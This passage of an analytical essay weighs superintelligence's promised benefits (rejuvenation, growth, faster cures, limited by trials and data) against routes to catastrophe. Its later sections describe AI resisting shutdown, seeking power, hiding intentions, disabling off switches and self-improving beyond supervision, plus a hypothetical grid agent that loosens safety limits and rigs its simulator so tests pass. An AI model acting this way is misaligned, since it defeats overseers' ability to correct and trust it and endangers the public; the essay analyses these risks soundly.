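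The arithmetic behind the 1,400-year figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether rejuvenation is possible. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But it is conservative only if medicine can stop ageing completely, so that the risk of death no longer rises with age. At present, an adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life.

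Bostrom cites three earlier works, including *Machines of Loving Grace*, for the claim that superintelligence could achieve rejuvenation. But in that essay Amodei forecasts a lifespan of 150 years. He hopes that people who live that long might benefit from further advances and go on living as long as they like, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. No known physical law rules out rejuvenation, and a superintelligence might well find a way. The possibility is therefore worth taking seriously, but there is no basis here for giving it a date or a probability.

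### Much faster economic growth

The same increase in research could make people richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which AI-controlled robots build factories, power plants and more robots with hardly any human labour. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. From his starting figure of $2,000 per person, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth. China's figure is around $13,000, so reaching it would take ten years or more.

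He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine because economies depend on governments, institutions and people's willingness to change. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years if there is a large effort to distribute them.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will accelerate growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done. With n tasks, total output Y depends on the output of each task as follows:

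Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes ρ negative and means the scarcest task limits total output. Suppose σ is 0.5 and there are ten tasks, each with an output of 10. Total output is then 1. If AI makes nine of the tasks ten times as productive, the total rises to about 5.3. If it makes those nine infinitely productive, the total still rises only to 10. Moving people to the tenth task would raise output further, but after that it would grow only as fast as those people got better at the task or their numbers increased.

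Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to research, where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a more extreme version, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in about 2060. Real incomes cannot become infinite, so the result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Growth accelerates this much only once machines have taken over the last of the slow tasks.

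Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

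Much therefore depends on how soon AI can do the tasks that are hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past, which may be a poor guide if AI is a new kind of technology. Their measurements are also rough, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They warn that the numbers in their draft may change. Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI progress, which might not carry over to the rest of the economy. Both models help show which assumptions lead to which future, but neither is a reliable forecast. Even if output grew explosively, cures might not come as fast, because software and factories could account for most of the growth.

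### Protection against pandemics, war and other dangers

Bostrom sees superintelligence as a source of protection as well as wealth and health. He thinks the danger to humanity from other powerful technologies is likely to grow even if nobody builds superintelligence. A superintelligence that shared human aims could predict the consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid wars, and counter engineered diseases and other new threats.

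AI could help protect against engineered pandemics, since a system that can design medicines quickly could also design vaccines and treatments for a new virus. The case that it would promote peace is weaker. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and it gives authoritarian governments better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get a lead in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. The protection would then depend partly on who controls the AI, and a country outside the coalition might see the same AI as a threat.

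Science could also speed up so much that it creates dangers faster than people can deal with them. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay the benefits may make the risks arrive sooner. Developing a cure requires every step to work, but an attacker may need to break only one part of a system, for example by using AI to hack a bank network or a virology laboratory.

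MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that leaders would have too little time to make decisions. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, which would have cut the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier course. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some new dangers, such as novel weapons, to arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust to protect against them.

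## What limits the speed of cures, and which benefits need superintelligence

Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years assumes that medical research is held back largely by a shortage of intelligence. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, thinks cancer research needs data, time and money more than it needs intelligence. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), also known as *AI vs Cancer*, makes the fullest case for this view. When her father was diagnosed with the oesophageal cancer that killed him, about 20% of patients survived for five years. Fourteen years later, the figure was 21.9%.

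Javorsky is enthusiastic about narrow AI and wants more money for tools that predict toxicity, detect cancer early or help run trials, but she objects to counting on superintelligence instead. Her employer campaigns against building superintelligence, which is a reason to check her evidence carefully. But McCarty, a critic more sympathetic to Amodei, lists several of the same obstacles.

### More knowledge without many more drugs

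By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. Javorsky points out that new drug approvals have not kept pace, and that there are already more trained scientists than laboratories can support. In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) spelled backwards. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* says the trend continued even as the cost of reading DNA fell sharply.

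This history is good evidence that cheaper tools and more publications do not produce cures by themselves. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because publishing more papers does not improve anyone's ability to understand them. If anything, the literature being too large for any person to read is a reason to want AI that can read it all.

Javorsky also overstates the lack of progress. Her summary of the essay describes cancer mortality as "largely flat", but Amodei cites a steady fall in death rates. She also compares the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion that investors were expected to put into building superintelligence in 2026. This comparison is rough, because much of the larger sum pays for data centres that also serve ordinary users, and the smaller sum leaves out drug companies' spending on cancer research.

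### Experiments on living things, and data that nobody collected

Some experiments can't be sped up because they depend on how fast an animal's or person's body changes. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of measuring a primate's lifespan. There is no practical way to make many such measurements quickly. Mice age much faster, but Javorsky says that 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people. Most of the treatments found by a robotic laboratory that ran mouse experiments ten times as fast might therefore fail in people too.

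Cancer researchers have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of structures that AlphaFold learned from. Hospitals hold huge numbers of patient records, but they designed the records largely for billing and rarely measure people before they become ill. Scientists also seldom publish failed experiments, and by Javorsky's figure up to 70% of biomedical findings cannot be reproduced. An AI system trained on this literature would also learn its mistakes. Other data are hard to collect because researchers generally have to kill a tumour cell to find out what is inside it, so they can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug.

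Javorsky says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with enough graphics chips to cover the Earth. So even a superintelligence could not simulate the body by brute force, but there may be shortcuts. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how its atoms move. It needed the Protein Data Bank to learn this, though, so a shortcut for the whole body would probably need a great deal of data too. Living things are also hard to predict from their parts. In an experiment McCarty describes, scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, and about 40% of the animals died soon after birth while the rest seemed entirely normal.

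Researchers have begun to collect better data. UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, with scans and thousands of measurements of their bodies. No AI system could have shortened those 20 years, but the data now exist, and a superintelligence might find far more in them than anyone has so far.

### Differences between tumours

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and two patients with the same kind often have different mutations. Cells within a single tumour differ too, so a drug may kill most of them and leave a few that grow back. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky says the realistic hope is for personalised treatments that keep cancer under control, much as doctors manage diabetes.

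More intelligence should help with designing a separate treatment for every patient, because that takes an enormous amount of expert work. But when a treatment is made for one person, there are no earlier patients to learn from, and making it is expensive. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that CAR-T therapy, which manufacturers usually make separately for each patient, costs more than $400,000. She wants AI to help lower that cost.

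### Waiting for results, and paying for them

A trial has to last long enough to show whether the treatment works. Javorsky says COVID-19 symptoms appear within about 7 to 10 days of infection, so researchers could soon see whether a vaccine worked, while cancer trials may need to follow patients for five or six years. The COVID-19 vaccines also drew on more than a decade of earlier mRNA research, so their development is weak evidence that a chronic disease could be cured in nine months. Trials also need patients, and AI can propose new drugs much faster than hospitals can recruit patients to test them.

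Even a promising drug may never reach patients if nobody expects to make money from it. Researchers used AI to identify the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but it is still unavailable. Javorsky blames the economics of antibiotics. Patients take them only briefly, and doctors save new ones for infections that resist the old ones.

Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is a clearer example. Teslo explains in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that it has an unusually good animal test. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict well which drugs will work. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years,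 which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap existing drugs probably discourage investment too. Still, if companies hesitate to test drugs that are likely to work, better candidates from AI will not be enough.

### How one slow step limits the whole process

Suppose AI accelerates a share p of the total time by a factor s. The whole process then becomes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

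This is Amdahl's law, from computer science. The term 1 − p is the part of the original time that AI leaves unchanged, and p/s is the time the rest takes once AI speeds it up.

A new drug takes roughly five years to reach human trials and another eight to win approval. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 5.1 years from a company's first funding to Phase 1, though it covers only nine companies and the range is wide. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, gives a median of about eight years from human trials to approval for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. Other estimates are longer, such as the 10.5 years in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. If AI speeds up only the early work, and the two stages take 5 and 8 years, then p, the share of the total time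 that AI speeds up, is 5/13, or about 0.38.

| What AI changes | Years before trials | Years in trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Halves the early work | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Makes the early work instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Halves both parts | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 2 |

A tenfold speed-up would cut the time from first idea to approval to 1.3 years, so AI would have to eliminate most of the time now spent on trials.

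Laboratory research could speed up much more. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of experiments. Three of the 12 months are biological processes that nobody can speed up. If future AI made the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the rest of the experiments 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months, with the biological processes taking up 83% of that time.

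That is a tenfold speed-up, the same as Amodei's lower figure, but it depends on the factors of 100 and 25. The researchers took these from cases where AI or automation had greatly sped up particular tasks. They asked eight senior biomedical scientists whether the factors were plausible. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the factor was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about carrying them out. The survey was small and predates the much stronger models of 2026.

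*Timelines of translational science* measures how long drugs took to develop, counting from the beginnings of the science they depend on. The median was 29 years to the first clinical trials and 36 years to the first approval. If AI compressed the 29 years into three and the trials still took eight, the first drug would arrive after about 11 years instead of 36. More intelligence would therefore help most where the basic science is missing, and least where a good drug is already waiting for a trial.

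### Fewer failures

Amdahl's law applies to the time it takes to develop one drug, but patients also benefit if more drugs succeed. Teslo puts the current success rate of drugs entering trials at about 10%. If AI raised it to 50%, the same number of candidates would yield five times as many drugs, even if each took as long as before. Each successful drug should also cost less, because trials and failures account for most of the cost of a new drug, which ProMarket puts at roughly $2.6 billion.

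More large trials would still be needed. Most drugs that now fail do so in smaller trials before Phase 3. At a Phase 3 success rate of 58%, ten approvals require about 17 drugs to enter that phase. Fifty approvals would require at least 50, about three times as many, even if every one succeeded.

To reach 50%, drugs would have to pass each of the three phases about 80% of the time. Better science has raised success rates before. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology, whose author invests in biotech companies. A similar improvement from AI would raise the overall rate to 20% or 30%.

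AI has not yet shown an effect that large. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. Phase 2 success rates were about the same for both groups. The Phase 1 gain is still useful, because the Phase 2 results suggest that the additional drugs that survive Phase 1 work about as often as the others. But the results give no evidence that AI is choosing better targets, which would probably raise Phase 2 success the most.

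These results also lag behind the technology. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* explains that developers can't change a drug's molecule once trials begin. Today's trials therefore mostly test what AI could design several years ago. Newer systems may do better, but it will take years to find out.

### Could trials themselves be shorter?

Faster trials would save many lives. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* examines a set of cancer treatments that took a median of 12 years from discovery or patent application to approval. In that time, patients worldwide lost a median of about a million years of life per treatment. The calculation assumes that every suitable patient would have received the treatment, so the true loss is smaller, but probably still large.

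Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company may be almost certain that its drug works and still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for enough fractures or deaths to compare the trial's groups.

I think Teslo is mostly right, but the two are connected. Other things being equal, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to demonstrate an effect twice as large. Smith and colleagues also found that many of the drugs approved fastest had dramatic effects. Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib took only about 2.8 years to go from its first trial to approval. Amgen gave it to patients with one mutation and extended the first trial as soon as the drug showed promise. The US regulator then granted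 early approval because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, and required further trials to confirm the benefit.

Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate measure, an early result that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. In *The Roadmap Forward*, the final part of her essay, Javorsky calls finding and validating surrogates the most valuable technical problem in medicine, because they could cut decade-long trials to a few years. AI could search for such measures in data from old trials and in collections like UK Biobank. But a surrogate can mislead, so researchers have to check it against what eventually happens to patients. Javorsky expects full validation to take at least one complete course of the disease, which for ageing could take decades.

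Institutions can slow this down further. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. The main obstacles were that different companies held the data, few people had a reason to pay for a measure that everyone could use, and the approval process was long and unclear. A superintelligence could analyse the combined data quickly, but only if the companies shared their data.

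Several other changes would speed up trials without superintelligence, including running more of them in parallel. Platform trials test several drugs at once, often against a shared control group, which reduces the number of patients needed. These and other flexible designs made up 19% of trials in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). AI can also search medical records for suitable patients, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes. Approval rules also affect speed. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews, that companies can begin treating patients there about twice as fast as in the United States.

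The Century of Biology presents a thought experiment in which trials cost a tenth as much and new surrogate measures make many of them five times as fast. It raises the possibility that approvals could rise from about 50 a year to 500. However, the average time for clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This was partly because the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Much of the time between trials goes to planning and paperwork, which AI should be able to shorten.

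### Slow adoption

After regulators approve a new treatment or tool, doctors and hospitals still have to adopt it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption has its own speed limits, so medicine could change slowly even if AI improves very quickly. Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey supports this, since all eight scientists rated the research community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on progress. Peer review, for example, took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer typically spends about six hours on a paper in each round.

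Availability also differs between countries. Companies launched 79 new drugs in 2025, 30 of them only in China. But adoption can be fast when the benefit is obvious and governments pay, as with COVID-19 vaccines, which billions of people received within about a year of the first approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades seems more plausible for reorganising hospitals around AI than for prescribing a pill that clearly works.

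### Sorting the benefits

The time superintelligence would save on a cure depends on the disease. If researchers already know the right target, a superintelligence could save most of the five years of early work and avoid some failures, but its drugs would still need trials. If nobody knows what causes the disease, it might save decades of basic research. With tool AI alone, people would wait only a little longer for some cures and much longer for others.

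Rejuvenation is different because nobody has proposed a way for tools to achieve it within years. A commenter on the forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* suggests that superintelligence might do it by running trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips, building microscopic robots to repair the damage of ageing, and simulating the equivalent of decades-long human trials. This is speculative, and the simulations would be limited by the same lack of data as any other model of the body.

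The table sorts the main benefits on this basis. The first group is based on measured results, and the second on a judgment about what tools could eventually do. Benefits are in the third group only because forecasts of rapid progress on them depend on superintelligence or something close to it, and some of them may be impossible.

| Group | Benefit | Reason for the placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
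| Narrow tools already deliver it | Better and cheaper weather forecasts | Forecasting agencies use AI models every day and check them against the weather |
| Narrow tools already deliver it | Less work for radiologists in breast screening | A large randomised trial measured the saving |
| Narrow tools already deliver it | Fewer injuries from cars on city streets | Driverless cars have a much lower injury-crash rate than human drivers |
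| Tools would probably deliver it later | New antibiotics | AI has already found candidates, and weak sales hold them back, so the delay might be short |
| Tools would probably deliver it later | Better control of many cancers | Tools already help with detection and drug design, but superintelligence might personalise treatment sooner |
| Tools would probably deliver it later | Effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease | The basic science is incomplete, so superintelligence could save the most time |
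| Only superintelligence, or AI close to it, has been proposed on a short timescale | Cures for most diseases within ten years | This needs a roughly tenfold speed-up across many diseases at once, including their trials |
| Only superintelligence, or AI close to it, has been proposed on a short timescale | Rejuvenation within years | It needs major discoveries about ageing and a way to avoid decades of trials |
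| Only superintelligence, or AI close to it, has been proposed on a short timescale | Explosive economic growth | Machines would have to take over nearly all work, including research |

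## How superintelligence could disempower or kill humanity

A superintelligence would have to find and carry out plans that people cannot think of in order to cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure. This ability could also make it dangerous, because people might not recognise a harmful plan in time to stop it. Researchers describe four main routes to catastrophe: AI systems could pursue goals that nobody intended, they could improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, companies and governments could gradually stop needing people, or a few people could use AI to seize power over everyone else.

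### Extinction, disempowerment and permanence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse. Extinction means every human is dead. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it, although people might still be alive and even rich.

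Human extinction would be irreversible, and disempowerment by a superintelligence could be too. People have often won back lost freedom, but the tyrants they faced grew old and died, and relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. A superintelligence would not age or need people to carry out its orders, and if power helped it achieve its goals, it would have a reason to prevent any revolt. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but get no second chance with existential risks.

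Extinction is harder to bring about than disempowerment. People live across the world in very different conditions, and some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Showing that AI could disable a power grid, for example, does not show that all three would fail. Disempowerment could make those failures more likely, because people who no longer controlled their land, food or energy would survive only if whatever controlled those resources let them.

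### Goals that nobody intended

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI, its misaligned goals will lead to human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of programming them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can set a system's weights by hand to give it a particular aim. Developers can only reward behaviour they like, and several different goals may produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food and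 produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Today's models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent it, and in the Hugging Face incident they attacked targets that nobody had chosen.

The next step in the argument is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and time, and very hard to achieve after someone switches the system off. A system could therefore resist shutdown and acquire resources without hating people or being conscious. But *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would pursue it. The second claim needs further support, because a system's only goal might be to finish a small task by Friday, or it might give obeying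 the law priority over any result.

Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what a deliberate takeover would require. The system must be able to make plans and act on them, and it must have goals that a takeover would help it achieve. It must also see a realistic chance of success, or it would do better to cooperate. Good behaviour from weak systems is therefore limited evidence about strong ones, because a misaligned system with no chance of success might behave well too.

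According to Scher and colleagues, such a system could kill people if it became far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. It might kill them deliberately, to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect, much as builders destroy an anthill without having anything against ants. For instance, a system trying to gain ever more computing power might cover farmland with power stations.

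Developers could interrupt this sequence by finding a way to instil goals reliably, detecting bad goals in testing, or denying the system access to money, networks and laboratories. Scher and colleagues doubt these measures will be ready in time, so they want governments to halt AI progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. The last resort is to switch a dangerous system off, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists reasons this might fail. The system might hide its intentions, disable its off switch or spread like a computer virus, and if it ran power grids and banks, turning it off could do enormous damage. People might still succeed in disabling it, according to the same analysis.

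### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Understanding what someone wants does not make a system pursue it. A student can know that a teacher wants the class to learn and still study only what will be on the exam. A common objection is that a system clever enough to cure cancer would surely understand that its makers did not want it to kill the patients. It probably would, but if it had a different goal, it could use that understanding to appear obedient.

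The objection does weaken older stories in which a machine takes an order too literally. Language models learn a lot from text about what people want, so developers don't have to describe this from scratch. They have to make the model act on what it has learned, which may be easier. They also have to check that they have succeeded, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

### A theorem about imperfect objectives

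*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) expresses part of the argument about misaligned goals mathematically. It studies objectives that score an AI system only on outcomes, so a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the designer cares about many things and can give the system only an imperfect copy of those preferences. The system learns how its environment works, then chooses the plan that scores best on the copy.

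Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with two robots. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would use all its skill to rearrange the world into some arbitrary state, which would probably be terrible for people. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold between these two cases. Their theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the copy must contain to keep the expected result above the threshold:

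information needed, in bits ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome by trying, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. It grows as good outcomes become rarer.

Even if the designer describes one safe outcome in full, circumstances may make that exact outcome impossible, so the system also needs a second choice, a third and so on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to list about a million outcomes.

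The size of the requirement depends on the values assumed. Suppose a perfect outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 after an allowance for variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is small compared with AI training datasets. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but nobody has measured whether the designer of a real system could meet it.

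The proof also assumes that the designer sets the objective before the system learns about its environment and never corrects it. It assumes that the system knows its environment well and finds the best plan available, and that which outcomes are achievable is unrelated to which ones the designer likes. The least realistic assumption is that learning whether one outcome is good or bad gives no information about any other. For example, anyone who objects to one future without breathable air will object to the rest. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which the system can generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. They argue that the requirement could remain huge, but they support this with a special case in which similar outcomes are equally achievable.

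One example is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for preventing outages and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages occur because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent could not do this, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The power company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance.

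Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer provides, some combination of objective and capability limit gives a better result than an untrained system, provided that some untrained behaviours are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It gives some theoretical support to tool AI, but it does not provide a way to find the right limit, and the improvement might be tiny. The theorem does not cover cases where the designer keeps correcting the objective while the system works. It also does not directly cover present language models, because developers usually freeze their weights after training and the models do not explicitly maximise a score when people use them.

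### How a mind in a computer could get physical power

A system with bad goals still needs a way to achieve them. Sceptics point out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the cleverest people rarely rule the world. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an AI system would need more than intelligence to cause a catastrophe by itself. Their other conditions are autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, strategic skill and weak safeguards.

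A system on the internet could get some of this access without a body. It could earn or steal money, pay people to do physical work, persuade them to help, or break into the computers that run factories and power grids. Robots would reduce its need for people. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that knowledge can release unexpected power. Before physicists understood chain reactions, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. William Leahy, a US admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

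Skeptics often ask for a detailed scenario. Nielsen replies that if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and that anyone who thinks of one has good reason not to publish it. This is a fair explanation for the missing details, but it makes the claim hard to test, and people who don't share Nielsen's intuition about undiscovered dangers have little reason to adopt it.

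The physical obstacles that slow the search for cures would slow an AI system too, because it would have to run experiments, build equipment and wait for results. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many such bottlenecks and then run into new ones. Anyone who thinks it could reverse ageing within years is assuming that it can overcome most of them, so they cannot consistently say that it would be physically powerless. Someone who expects cures to take decades can more reasonably expect a takeover to be slow as well, which would give people longer to notice it.

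### AI that builds its successors

People would have less time if AI took over the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. So far this is only partial, because people still choose most of the research directions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

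Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the small research task of speeding up a program that trains an AI model. In May 2025, Claude made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success, so the task tests how well Claude can carry out research rather than whether it can choose what to research.

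A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests that AI could speed up safety research as well as capability research.

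Claude's judgment about what to try next also seems to be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked its models to suggest a better one. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Choosing only moments when researchers had done badly favours the models, but the results give some evidence of a trend.

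By Amdahl's law, if people still do 5% of the work at the same speed as before, the whole process can become at most 20 times as fast. Human judgment would then be the main limit on the speed of progress as well as the main safeguard, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to remove it. Anthropic already expects human review of code to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

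The danger is greatest if AI systems design, train and test their own successors. A hidden flaw in one generation's goals could pass to the next, and people would know little beyond what the AI systems reported. Scher and colleagues think this process could produce AI well above human level within months or a few years. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023 that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that the alignment techniques of the time would therefore not scale to superintelligence.

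For AI self-improvement to end in catastrophe, AI would have to take over choosing research directions, have enough chips and electricity to keep improving, and get too far ahead of human supervision. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control is not necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with a wide enough margin. Anthropic thinks progress could stall but probably won't, because none of the trends it measures has slowed.

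The safest time to intervene is before AI can build itself, while people still understand the systems they are stopping. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide to be in place before that point, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, would go further and delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

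### Would competing AIs keep one another in check?

An AI system that improved itself much faster than others might soon have no serious rivals. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks this is unlikely. According to Koçak and colleagues, who draw on an interview, he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and these assistants would block its messages much as a spam filter does.

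*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from biology and game theory that even misaligned AGI would probably not wipe people out, because agents that can hurt one another often end up cooperating or keeping out of one another's way. This tendency gives people some protection while AI depends on them to make chips and maintain power stations. It would give them much less if robots could do that work, because AI would no longer have to bargain with people. Similarly, European empires balanced one another for centuries, but this did little to protect the peoples they colonised.

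LeCun's defence is stronger if some powerful AI systems really are on people's side. If similar training gives them all the same flaw, having more of them would not help. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but Koçak and colleagues find that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

### Gradual disempowerment

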